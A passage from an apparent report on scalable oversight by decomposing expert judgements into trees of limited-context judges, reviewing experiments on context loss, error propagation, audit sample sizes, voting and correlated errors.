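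In the stroke trial, a judge who knows only that 50 of 2,000 patients are missing will reasonably call that a low number. This answer has local correctness, meaning that it is right given the inputs its node received. But 40 of the 50 had left the drug group, and the verdict rested on a difference of 30 strokes, so the answer lacks true correctness, which means being right about the full source. An experiment that scored only local correctness would miss this loss.

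Two further arms make the result easier to interpret.

| Arm | What each judge sees | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Material for one question, and answers passed to it | (starting point) |
| Full source | The same, plus the whole report | Against the limited arm: the cost of limited context |
| Filler | The same as the limited arm, plus useless text of the report's length | Against the limited arm: the effect of length alone |
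| One judge | The whole report and every question | Against the full-source arm: the cost of dividing the work |

The filler arm controls for input length, which can change how a model responds even if the added text is worthless. People would notice the filler and skip it, so with human judges it may be better to fix the time each one spends. The limited and full-source arms also need the same number of steps. Otherwise a difference between them might come from the extra steps, each of which is another chance to think and to make a mistake.

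The arm with one judge is needed to measure the loss from dividing the work separately from the loss from limiting context. In an invented example, one judge is right 80% of the time, while judges who divide the work are right 70% of the time with the full source and 50% with limited context. Dividing the work then lowers accuracy by 10 points, which more reading would not restore, and limiting context lowers it by another 20.

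Some debate experiments also hide a text from the judge, but there the hidden text stands in for expertise that the judge lacks.

### One step of an argument about a film review

In 2020, Ought tested human judges who had limited context, using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The same expert then argued for the claim, even when it was false. A second expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotes from the review.

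Each argument came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw the claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotes, again with rebuttals. These trees had about four steps on average.

A judge at depth 2 saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another judge saw the main claim and the subclaims, and had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

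The depth-0 results showed that the judges had no useful prior knowledge. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

To combine several people's estimates of a step, Ought had to decide how much weight to give the sceptics and how high the combined estimate had to be for acceptance. For each depth, it chose the settings that let it accept the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

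| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These gains are modest, since rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. They also depend heavily on the settings. The best setting at depth 2 accepted a step if the most sceptical judge, or one close to it, thought the step at least 23% likely. Ought reports accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% under three other settings.

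The judges did find some of the bad steps. For each step, Ought used the 25th percentile of the judges' answers, a fairly sceptical estimate. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims contained a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims.

With a cut-off of 50% on the same measure, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Two examples show that this can happen for quite different reasons.

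One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. The evidence against the claim was scattered across a review that might run to 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200. A judge who accepted the claim had answered sensibly from the text they were shown. The mistake came from the limited context, and more care would not have prevented it.

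Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer had emphasised the political statement and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them showed that the politics was the reason for the excitement, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap even though it was visible in the step itself, so better training or smaller steps might have been enough to catch it. The rebuttal couldn't help, because a quote from a review can't show what an argument has left out.

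Judges also rejected 12 true claims. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. One reviewer, for example, conveyed approval through a long paragraph about a character's miserable day, and no single sentence in it gave much evidence of the film's quality. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the 12 errors.

Ought listed many weaknesses in the experiment. It chose the settings after seeing the data. Its own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some depth-2 judges saw up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges saw 400. Even so, the results don't show a significant difference between the two depths. Some people judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgements from anyone who reported that this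 gave them extra context. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

A more important limitation for this section is that no group of ordinary participants read the whole review, or even the whole argument, before judging the claim. The experiment suggests that judges with limited context can do somewhat better than chance, but without that comparison it can't measure how much accuracy they lost.

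### Separate contexts for a language model

Researchers can run such comparisons far more easily on language models, since a model starts each call with no memory of the last one. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

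One experiment compared three ways for a model to answer questions. In step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote out its thoughts and then answered. In decomposition in one context, it wrote subquestions, such as when a band formed, and answered them in the same text. In decomposition in separate contexts, a new call to the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the answers. Accuracy was 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning, 85.6% for decomposition in one context and 81.8% for decomposition in separate contexts.

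The drop of 3.8 points between the two kinds of decomposition may not come entirely from limited context, because moving to separate contexts changed the information available to the model for each subquestion and also replaced one call with many. Distinguishing these effects would take another arm that uses separate calls but includes the original question in each. Bad wording may also have caused some of the loss, since the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own and then repeated it without fixing it.

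The same study found a benefit of limited context. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points for step-by-step reasoning, 29.1 for one context and only 9.2 for separate contexts. Subtracting these drops from the earlier scores puts separate contexts ahead, at about 73%, against 65% for step-by-step reasoning and 57% for one context. A call can't follow a hint it isn't given, so a small loss of accuracy on honest material might be acceptable if someone is trying to sway the judges.

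### The same steps, with and without the original problem

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the missing arm in *The Decomposition Tax*. They had language models solve mathematics problems through a fixed sequence of calls. The main version had four calls. In the first, the model listed the quantities in the problem and what it had to find. In the second, it wrote down the expressions to compute, and in the last, it gave the answer in a set format.

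In the strict arm, every call after the first received only the previous call's output. In the full arm, it also received the original problem. Both arms used the same model, number of calls, instructions and maximum response length. Bu and colleagues ran 21 open models, with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters, on two problem sets. GSM-Hard is a harder rewrite of school word problems, and MATH-500 covers more advanced mathematics. Each combination of model, problem set and sequence used 200 problems.

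The largest loss in the main set of tests was for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict arm and 55.5% in the full arm, so limiting the context lowered its score by 40.5 points. The same model solved 79.5% when it did everything in a single call. Showing each call the original problem therefore recovered 63% of the 64.5 points lost in the strict arm, leaving a gap of 24 points.

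That was the worst case, but losses were common. Of the 20 models that ran the four-call sequence on each problem set, 17 had a statistically clear loss on MATH-500, and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. Gemma 4 12B, a newer model, solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but lost 37.0 percentage points with the four-call sequence.

For the filler control, Bu and colleagues kept the layout of the original problem but left at most one of its words. This filler added at least 60% as many tokens (the units in which models process text) as the real problem. Accuracy did not rise for any of the three models and changed by at most a point. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit. However, they ran this control only on GSM-Hard, and the largest loss was on MATH-500.

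Showing the later calls half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing them three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it. An experimenter who gives judges a bit more context and sees no improvement could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that context doesn't matter.

Changing a single instruction had a large effect. In a shorter sequence of three calls, Bu and colleagues varied what the first call had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma 3 12B lost on MATH-500 because of limited context.

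| What the first call passed on | As a list | As prose |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 36.5 | 11.5 |
| The same, plus every stated relationship between the quantities | 7.0 | 4.5 |

In an invented problem, a pen costs $3, a notebook costs $4 more than a pen, and someone buys five notebooks. A list that reads "$3, $4, 5 notebooks, find the total" has every number but omits that $4 is the difference between the two prices. The next call may well multiply 5 by 4 and answer $20, when the correct answer is $35. In the stroke trial, a note that 50 patients are missing has the same defect if it omits how many are missing from each group.

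Asking for relationships in the list reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The later calls in the strict arm still couldn't see the original problem, but they did better because they received a better note.

Bu and colleagues also tested which call should get the original problem if only one can. When one hand-off in the middle of the sequence dropped information, giving the problem to the call just after it worked better than giving it to the call just before, for all seven models on both problem sets. On MATH-500, giving it to the earlier call was slightly worse than giving it to neither. A decomposition tree branches, unlike these sequences, but the result suggests that the people who recombine answers may need the full source more than the people at the leaves do.

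It is hard to predict which hand-offs will cause trouble. Bu and colleagues wrote a rule for predicting this from the instructions alone and sealed their predictions before testing them. Of the four predictions that could distinguish their rule from a simpler one, three failed and the fourth was void. They did succeed by measuring instead, showing the problem to one call at a time and recording how much accuracy recovered.

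These experiments tested models solving mathematics problems, so the sizes of the losses probably don't carry over to people judging expert work. A mathematics problem usually contains little irrelevant material, so dropping one condition can make the answer wrong. A trial report contains plenty of material that most judges don't need, but its important relationships are also harder to name in advance. On the one non-mathematical task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these involved only two models.

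The strict arm hid both the original problem and all earlier calls' outputs except the most recent one, so the measured loss combines the effects of hiding both. Bu and colleagues also did not test whether the strict arm would catch up if it used its extra computing for something else, such as a second attempt.

The divided sequence usually did worse than a single call, even with the original problem in view. That is a good reason not to divide the work for someone who only wants the answer. In oversight, however, an expert's task is split because no available judge can do all of it.

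### Putting the context back into split claims

Many automated fact-checking systems split a passage of ordinary prose into short claims, check each one against evidence and combine the results. This can catch errors that a single reading misses. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when a sentence with three assertions is checked as a whole, evidence for two of them can obscure the evidence against the third.

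A claim's meaning can change when it is taken out of its paragraph. In an example from *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025), an automatic checker marked as true a claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but the passage was about *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry did not appear. On biographies written by language models, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on 17% to 19% of claims, depending on the method used. Most of the changes were from false to true, often because the context explained who "he" or "she" was.

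Wanner and colleagues then had a person examine 100 claims, from a different set of texts, on which the checker had changed its verdict. The person agreed with 16% of the checker's verdicts on the bare claims and 77% of its verdicts on versions with the context written in. Only 54% of the bare claims contained enough information to judge, compared with 88% of the rewritten ones. These figures suggest that when context changed a verdict, it usually changed it for the better. They don't show how often fact-checkers go wrong overall, because the sample included only claims whose verdicts had changed.

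Rewriting a claim can introduce a new error, though. One true claim was only that a Mexican wrestler had begun a wrestling career. The rewritten version added a real name that belonged to someone else, so the checker marked the whole claim false. Wanner and colleagues address this by supplying the claim and its context separately and asking only about the claim. The same format could work for human judges, who would get a question and a background note and be told not to grade the note.

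Giving a judge more context doesn't always help. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into parts. Human annotators read news articles and marked the sentences that bore on each part. A language model then judged each rumour from a list of its parts, a label for each part (such as true or false) and the evidence. One version of the list put the matching sentences beside each part, while the other repeated all the evidence after every part.

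Short, relevant extracts (matched evidence) helped only when the model also had reasonable answers, or labels, for the parts. Without splitting, the model scored 56.4 out of 100. With correct labels, it scored 62.7 with matched evidence and 58.7 with all the evidence repeated, though the second gain could have been chance. With labels that came from another run of the model and contained mistakes, it scored 59.6 with matched evidence and 43.4 with repeated evidence. With no labels, it scored 54.9 with matched evidence and 58.1 with repeated evidence.

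The model saw all the parts together, so this experiment tested the effect of arranging context, not of hiding it. But someone had to read the articles to decide which sentences each part needed. In a tree of non-experts, choosing what each judge sees could be the part of the work that requires an expert.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the judge. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested several automatic checkers on claims from Wikipedia. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so that guessing scores 50. One way of splitting raised a weak checker's score from 54.8 to 56.9 but lowered a strong one's from 80.0 to 71.1. They explain this as a trade-off:

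change from splitting = *A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

Here *A* is the checker's accuracy on the parts or on the whole, *E* is the error that comes from splitting and from finding evidence for every part, and *e* is the smaller error from finding evidence once. In an invented example, *E* is 15% and *e* is 5%. A weak checker with 60% accuracy on wholes and 80% on parts gains 11 points from splitting. A strong checker with 85% accuracy on wholes and 92% on parts loses about 2.5 points, because it had less to gain. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, where the judges are assumed to be weak. It also implies that a finding from able judges who didn't need the help may not apply to judges who do.

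### Why one failed decomposition is weak evidence

Hu and colleagues also checked longer answers written by ChatGPT, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker throughout. Balanced accuracy was 65.3 when it judged whole answers. It fell to 57.9 when one method split the same answers into about nine parts each, but was 67.3 with another method that produced about five parts. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in the nine-part splits and revise them, the first method's score rose to 67.0. Its low initial score therefore doesn't show that these answers split badly.

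Researchers have checked for errors in splitting, including vague references, needless fragments, changed meanings and missing logical relationships, such as one event causing another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of claims about numbers, reports that splitting lowered accuracy mainly because some subquestions concerned side issues and distracted the model from the central fact.

A successful decomposition shows that at least one exists, whereas a failed one shows only that a particular attempt didn't work. How much a failure should count depends on how good the attempt was. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that some type of expert judgement has a workable decomposition, and that a single attempt would find it 20% of the time if it exists. After one failure, the chance that it exists is

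(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

Five independent failures would lower it to 25%. A single failure would lower it to 17% if the attempt were good enough to succeed 80% of the time. One excellent attempt can therefore provide more evidence than several mediocre ones, especially since repeated attempts by one team using one template are hardly independent.

To find out where a failure happened, experimenters can give the full source to one judge at a time, as Bu and colleagues did with their models. If accuracy recovers when a particular judge sees everything, they can ask that judge what was missing, add it to the note that judge receives and try again on new cases. If accuracy stays low when every judge has the full source, limited context isn't the main problem. The questions may be too hard for these judges, or the tree may contain the wrong ones.

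Experimenters could excuse every failure in this way, so that no result ever counts against decomposition. To prevent this, they can decide beforehand how many revisions to allow and how long the notes between judges may be. The length limit is essential because a note that repeats the entire source loses nothing but saves no reading. Mathematics problems are often only a few lines long, so a list of every quantity and relationship comes close to restating the problem. Nobody could write such a list for a million lines of code, and a book summary built from summaries of passages must omit most of the relationships.

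A good test would use sources of increasing length while keeping the notes short. In Ought's film reviews, 300 characters instead of 200 would have been enough to correct the impression left by some misleading quotes, but for others the necessary context was spread throughout the review. If an expert's judgement depends mostly on context that is spread out in this way, the notes have to grow with the source, and better instructions will not make the parts separable.

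## How do errors in subtrees reach the final answer?

Judges will make some mistakes even when their notes are good. The third of the five conditions is that these mistakes stay small as answers move up the tree. Experimenters can't test this by scoring only the final answer, because a wrong verdict might come from a bad answer at one leaf, poor recombination or a tree with the wrong questions. To tell these causes apart, they can grade individual nodes, then replace some of the answers with better ones and see what changes.

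### Grading one node at a time

Experimenters sample nodes at every depth of the tree, from the leaves to the top question. An expert then grades each answer twice, first for local correctness, using only what the node received, and then for true correctness, using the full source. The local grade comes first because an expert who has read the full source can't easily ignore it.

| | Truly correct | Truly wrong |
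|---|---|---|
| **Locally correct** | The node worked | The judge reasoned well from wrong or incomplete inputs |
| **Locally wrong** | The judge's mistake happened to cancel out | The judge made a mistake, perhaps on top of bad inputs |

Suppose a leaf in the stroke trial contains the wrong answer that 25 patients left each group. The answer at the node above is then that the losses were balanced. This is locally correct because it follows from the leaf, but it is false, since 40 patients left the drug group and 10 left the placebo group. Training the judge of the upper node to reason better would not correct the error, because the mistake is in the leaf.

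In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 multiplications, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and compared each step of the models' working with a correct solution. Almost all of the earliest steps were right, but the share of fully correct steps fell towards zero as the working went on. Steps carried out correctly on wrong inputs usually outnumbered mistakes made on correct inputs, so wrong results often came from errors earlier in the working.

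Dziri and colleagues also found that a correct final answer was poor evidence of correct working. When the models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in the steps behind them. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised common products. Today's models are much better at such problems, but a tree of judges could have the same weakness if the person at the top already knows the answer and writes it down regardless of what the subtrees contain.

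A tree has many leaves and only one top question, so a simple random sample of nodes contains mostly leaves. Sampling the same number of nodes from each depth avoids this, but grading 75 top-level answers then requires 75 trees. If experimenters want the error rate for the whole tree, they also have to weight the results by the number of nodes at each depth. Because nodes in the same tree can share a mistake, 300 nodes from three trees provide less information than 300 nodes from 100 trees.

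### Two hundred summaries of one book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built trees of this kind on a large scale when they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. The tree for an average book had about 200 leaves, 20 nodes on the level above, and usually two more levels on top.

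People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two it had written. Reading an entire book took them more than 12 hours on average, so they worked on one node at a time, which was over 50 times faster than reading and summarising a book. They were told to judge each summary only against its direct input.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book and rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than human-written ones. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at each individual stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate at each level.

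That explanation is plausible, but the grading standard also differed, because people graded the stages against their inputs and the final summaries against the book. A top node's summary could reflect its inputs perfectly and still seem poor to someone who had read the book. Grading the same top nodes against both their inputs and the book would show how much of the drop came from the lower levels.

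A tree can go wrong without any judge noticing. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model had only the local context and wrote that it was a proposal of marriage. A judge who saw the same context could reasonably have accepted this. The judge of the next summary up would have received the proposal as a fact and been right to keep it. Every node between the passage and the final summary could therefore pass an audit of local correctness.

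Omissions can build up in the same way. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so it could be correct to leave them all out at the leaves, even if together they form a main theme of the book.

Errors in the lower levels also made the upper levels harder to check. People agreed less about which summary was better when the inputs were incoherent. Extra training on the leaves generally improved the ratings of the summaries one level up. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original text when the inputs were confusing, which might have stopped some errors from accumulating. They chose a simpler design without this option, partly because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

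One version of the model trained on only the first subtree of each book, which consisted of the first 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that combined them. Surprisingly, it summarised whole books about as well as a version trained on the full tree. Although it had learned from only the openings of novels, it could also summarise their endings, as well as summaries of other summaries.

This result is evidence of generalisation as much as of decomposition. Decomposition helped because the model couldn't read a whole book at once and people could judge a passage in minutes. But amplification relies on sound answers throughout the tree, and people didn't supervise most kinds of node in the first-subtree version. Its summaries were good because the model applied what it had learned from the nodes people had checked to the nodes they hadn't. People who use weak-to-strong training hope for similar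 generalisation.

Summarising is unusually well suited to applying what was learned on one subtree to others, because every node has the same task in the same format. In the stroke trial, counting dropouts is a very different skill from judging whether doctors could guess the next assignment, so training on one subtree would probably help less with the others.

Problems with the full-tree training may also explain the tie. The last full-tree version was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not find out why. They suggest causes such as noisy human judgements at the upper levels and too little practice on leaves, which were only about a third of the training tasks, and they could not rule out a bug. Feedback on the higher nodes added nothing in this project, but it might help if the full-tree training worked better.

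### Replacing one subtree

Grading shows where the errors are, but not which of them affect the verdict. To find out, experimenters can replace one subtree's answer with an expert's, leave the other subtrees alone and run the nodes above it again:

gain from a subtree = final accuracy with the expert's answer − final accuracy with the original answer

Models and people may answer differently when asked twice, so the run with the replacement answer should be compared with a second run that keeps the original. The expert who supplies the replacement shouldn't also be the held-out expert who scores the result.

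In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used this method on a system that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities in the picture. Another writes possible captions from that list without seeing the picture, and a third chooses the best one. Paid online workers corrected one component's output, the rest of the system ran as usual, and workers rated the new captions. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs.

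| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the list would help most, but in the experiment, correcting the choice of caption helped more.

Correcting one part can also make the whole worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list wrongly included a computer. Correcting the list made the caption less accurate, because the caption writer rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. A subtree may therefore contain serious errors even if correcting it doesn't improve the answer or makes it worse, because those errors may matter only once someone has fixed the node above.

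For this reason, experimenters should also replace subtrees in combination. Suppose two subtrees each contain an error that is enough on its own to ruin the verdict. Fixing only one gains nothing, but fixing both gains 30 points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing failures in AI agents, uses Shapley values for such cases. A fix's Shapley value is the gain from adding it, averaged over every possible order of fixes, so each subtree here would get 15 points.

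*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would make a failed run succeed, and notes that a run may have several. For example, if a leaf gives a wrong number and the node above accepts it, an expert could fix the verdict by correcting either step. By convention, the paper attributes the failure to the earliest such step. For oversight, it may be more useful to know which of the steps a non-expert could have caught.

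### Bad plans and bad answers

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) swapped whole models instead of individual answers. Its system answers questions that need several look-ups. A planner splits the question into subquestions, a searcher looks up each one in a copy of Wikipedia without seeing the original question, and a writer writes the final answer. The writer was the same model throughout, so any differences came from the planner or the searcher. The table shows the share of 3,869 questions on which the answer exactly matched the reference. The weak model was Qwen3-1.7B and the strong one was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

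| Planner | Searcher | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 27.9% |
| Strong | Weak | 39.2% |
| Strong | Strong | 41.8% |

A better planner added about 11 points and a better searcher only 2.6. Cai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the decomposition limits the system. However, they varied the planner while using the weakest searcher, and varied the searcher while using the strongest planner. The gap between the roles may be different in other combinations, and their own figures suggest that it is. With a medium-sized planner, replacing the weak searcher with a medium-sized one raised the score by 4.3 points, from 32.3% to 36.6%.

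One of their examples shows how a bad plan can lead to a wrong final answer even when every look-up is accurate. The task was to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The strong planner asked for his father and then for his father's mother, but the weak planner first asked for his mother. The searcher correctly replied that she was Anne Livingstone. The weak planner then asked about her parents, and the final answer was wrong.

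Grading the leaves would never reveal this failure, since each leaf is locally and truly correct, so an expert also needs to grade the splits. The expert should ask whether correct answers to the subquestions would be enough to answer the question above them. This matters more for basic amplification than for debate, because in amplification a non-expert who chooses the subquestions could choose them badly.

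After Cai and colleagues trained the weak searcher on selected examples, many of them from a stronger model, it did as well as the strong one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use weak judges at the leaves. But looking up somebody's father is easy, while some leaves in a clinical trial need a judgement that nobody can look up.

### How low must the error rate be?

Suppose every step in a tree must be right and errors at different steps are independent. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, that chance is 67% over 20 steps and under 2% over 200. For a 90% chance that all 200 steps are right, each would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

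An audit of ordinary size can't confirm such a low error rate. An expert who grades 300 randomly chosen nodes and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all nodes were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no mistakes about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. When no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, medical researchers use the same "rule of three" and set the upper limit on its rate at 3 divided by the number of patients.

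If each step had a 1% chance of error, a 200-step tree would contain at least one error 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). To show that the error rate is low enough to meet the 90% target, the expert would have to grade about 5,700 nodes without finding a mistake. If the 300 nodes are split equally among four depths, each depth has only 75, and finding no mistakes in those 75 would show only that the error rate at that depth is at most 4%.

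Graders' mistakes weaken the audit further. If an expert grader notices only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 nodes provides only as much evidence as about 240 perfectly graded ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 1.25%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects whenever it reports none. A random audit also offers little protection against someone who deliberately hides an error where graders are likely to miss it.

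A long tree can still be worth using if the alternative is worse. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, work out when splitting a problem beats solving it directly. They treat the accuracy of the tree as a product:

accuracy of the tree = accuracy of splitting × accuracy of merging × accuracy on part 1 × accuracy on part 2 × …

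None of these factors can be greater than 1, so their product can't be greater than any of them. The tree can therefore be more accurate than a direct attempt only if the accuracy of splitting times the accuracy of merging exceeds the accuracy of the direct attempt, and each part is easier than the whole.

Both conditions are necessary, but together they aren't enough. In an invented example, a judge answers the whole question correctly 60% of the time, splits it correctly 90% of the time and merges the answers correctly 85% of the time. Splitting and merging both succeed 76.5% of the time, which meets the first condition. But with four parts, the judge has to get each one right more than 94% of the time for the tree to be right more often than the direct answer. At 90% per part, the tree is right only 50% of the time.

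It isn't always enough for each subtask to be easier to judge than the main task, which is the standard Bowkis and colleagues set. If a tree needs all four of its parts to be right and each has 65% accuracy, the final answer would be right 18% of the time even with perfect splitting and merging, compared with 60% for a direct attempt. The parts have to be much easier than the whole, and the more parts there are, the easier each has to be.

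But direct attempts also get worse as problems grow. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to pick out one letter from every word in a list and join the letters together. In one set of tests, splitting the list didn't help with fewer than 20 words, but it was the better method by 50. On a task that involved counting the letters in each word and reversing the order of the list, splitting became the better method between five and seven words. A decomposition experiment should therefore include cases of several sizes, because a tree that does worse than a single judge on a two-page trial report might do better on a two-hundred-page one.

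### When redundancy helps

Under the product formula, a single error makes the answer wrong, but many errors don't change the verdict. If someone counts 41 missing patients in the stroke trial's drug group instead of 40, the verdict is just as unreliable as before. A verdict may also rest on several independent lines of evidence. If three lines each point the right way 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

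The node above can sometimes correct a subtree's error. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told their model that it could fix mistakes in the answers it was merging. When a subquestion was obviously flawed, such as a request to reverse a missing list, the model could ignore it and solve the original problem itself. This is less likely in oversight, because non-experts need the tree only when they can't answer the whole question alone.

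Another remedy is to repeat every step and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made new calls to a small language model, giving it the current position, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

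To calculate the effect, Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right answer, with probability *p*, competes against a single wrong one. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then

chance that the vote is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct 98% of the time and each step gets one vote, a 200-step tree has less than a 2% chance of being free of errors. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 92%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.8%. Either rule takes a few times as many votes.

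Voting only works if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Otherwise, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Repeated attempts must also fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running their model twice on 10,000 steps, and it was never wrong both times on the same step. Some steps were still unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

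The puzzle was a favourable case because every step was of the same kind and the instructions included a strategy that made the next move clear. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, and leave open whether some important problems cannot be broken down this way. In the stroke trial, nine out of ten non-experts might agree that losing 2.5% of patients is nothing to worry about, and a vote among them would then reliably produce the wrong answer.

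### When the errors are shared

Separate models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because if 15 voters were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

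Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that this was more common between more accurate models. Wei Dai hoped that copies of one model would share a goal, but they would also share misconceptions, so consulting a hundred copies may be little better than consulting one.

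Shared errors can make a flawless tree more likely. If 20 steps are each right 98% of the time and always fail together, all of them are right 98% of the time, compared with 67% when the errors are independent. But shared errors also remove the protection of votes and separate lines of evidence. An error rate per node doesn't show whether errors are shared. Experimenters can measure the overlap by having two judges answer the same nodes. If each judge is wrong on 2% of them and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on only about 4 nodes in 10,000.

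Recombination has the same problem even when every leaf is right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten safety studies that all rest on one theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any studies, that a safe model always passes a study, and that an unsafe one passes a third of the time. If the studies are independent, a model that passes all ten has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of being unsafe.

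Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case an unsafe model passes every study. Ten passes then leave about a 1 in 11 chance that the model is unsafe, and ten more studies based on the same theory would barely reduce that chance. Someone who treated the first ten studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000, even though each study was conducted honestly and its result was accurate.

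Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such overlap. AI researchers may share weights and training, human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods and assumptions. Some overlap is easy to spot, as when two studies use the same technique. But a group of studies can depend on one another even if no two are correlated, so checking them in pairs isn't enough. Basing the verdict on a few key studies would simplify the problem, but people would then have to trust whoever chose those studies.

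Decomposition can make shared assumptions harder to see, because the judge of each leaf doesn't know what the other leaves depend on. Experimenters could test whether the people who recombine the answers take shared assumptions into account. One group of judges would receive ten answers from ten separate sources, and another would receive ten equally favourable answers that all depend on one source. Both groups could trace the answers to their sources, but nobody would tell them whether the answers shared one. If the two groups are equally confident, the tree needs a node where someone checks what its leaves have in common.

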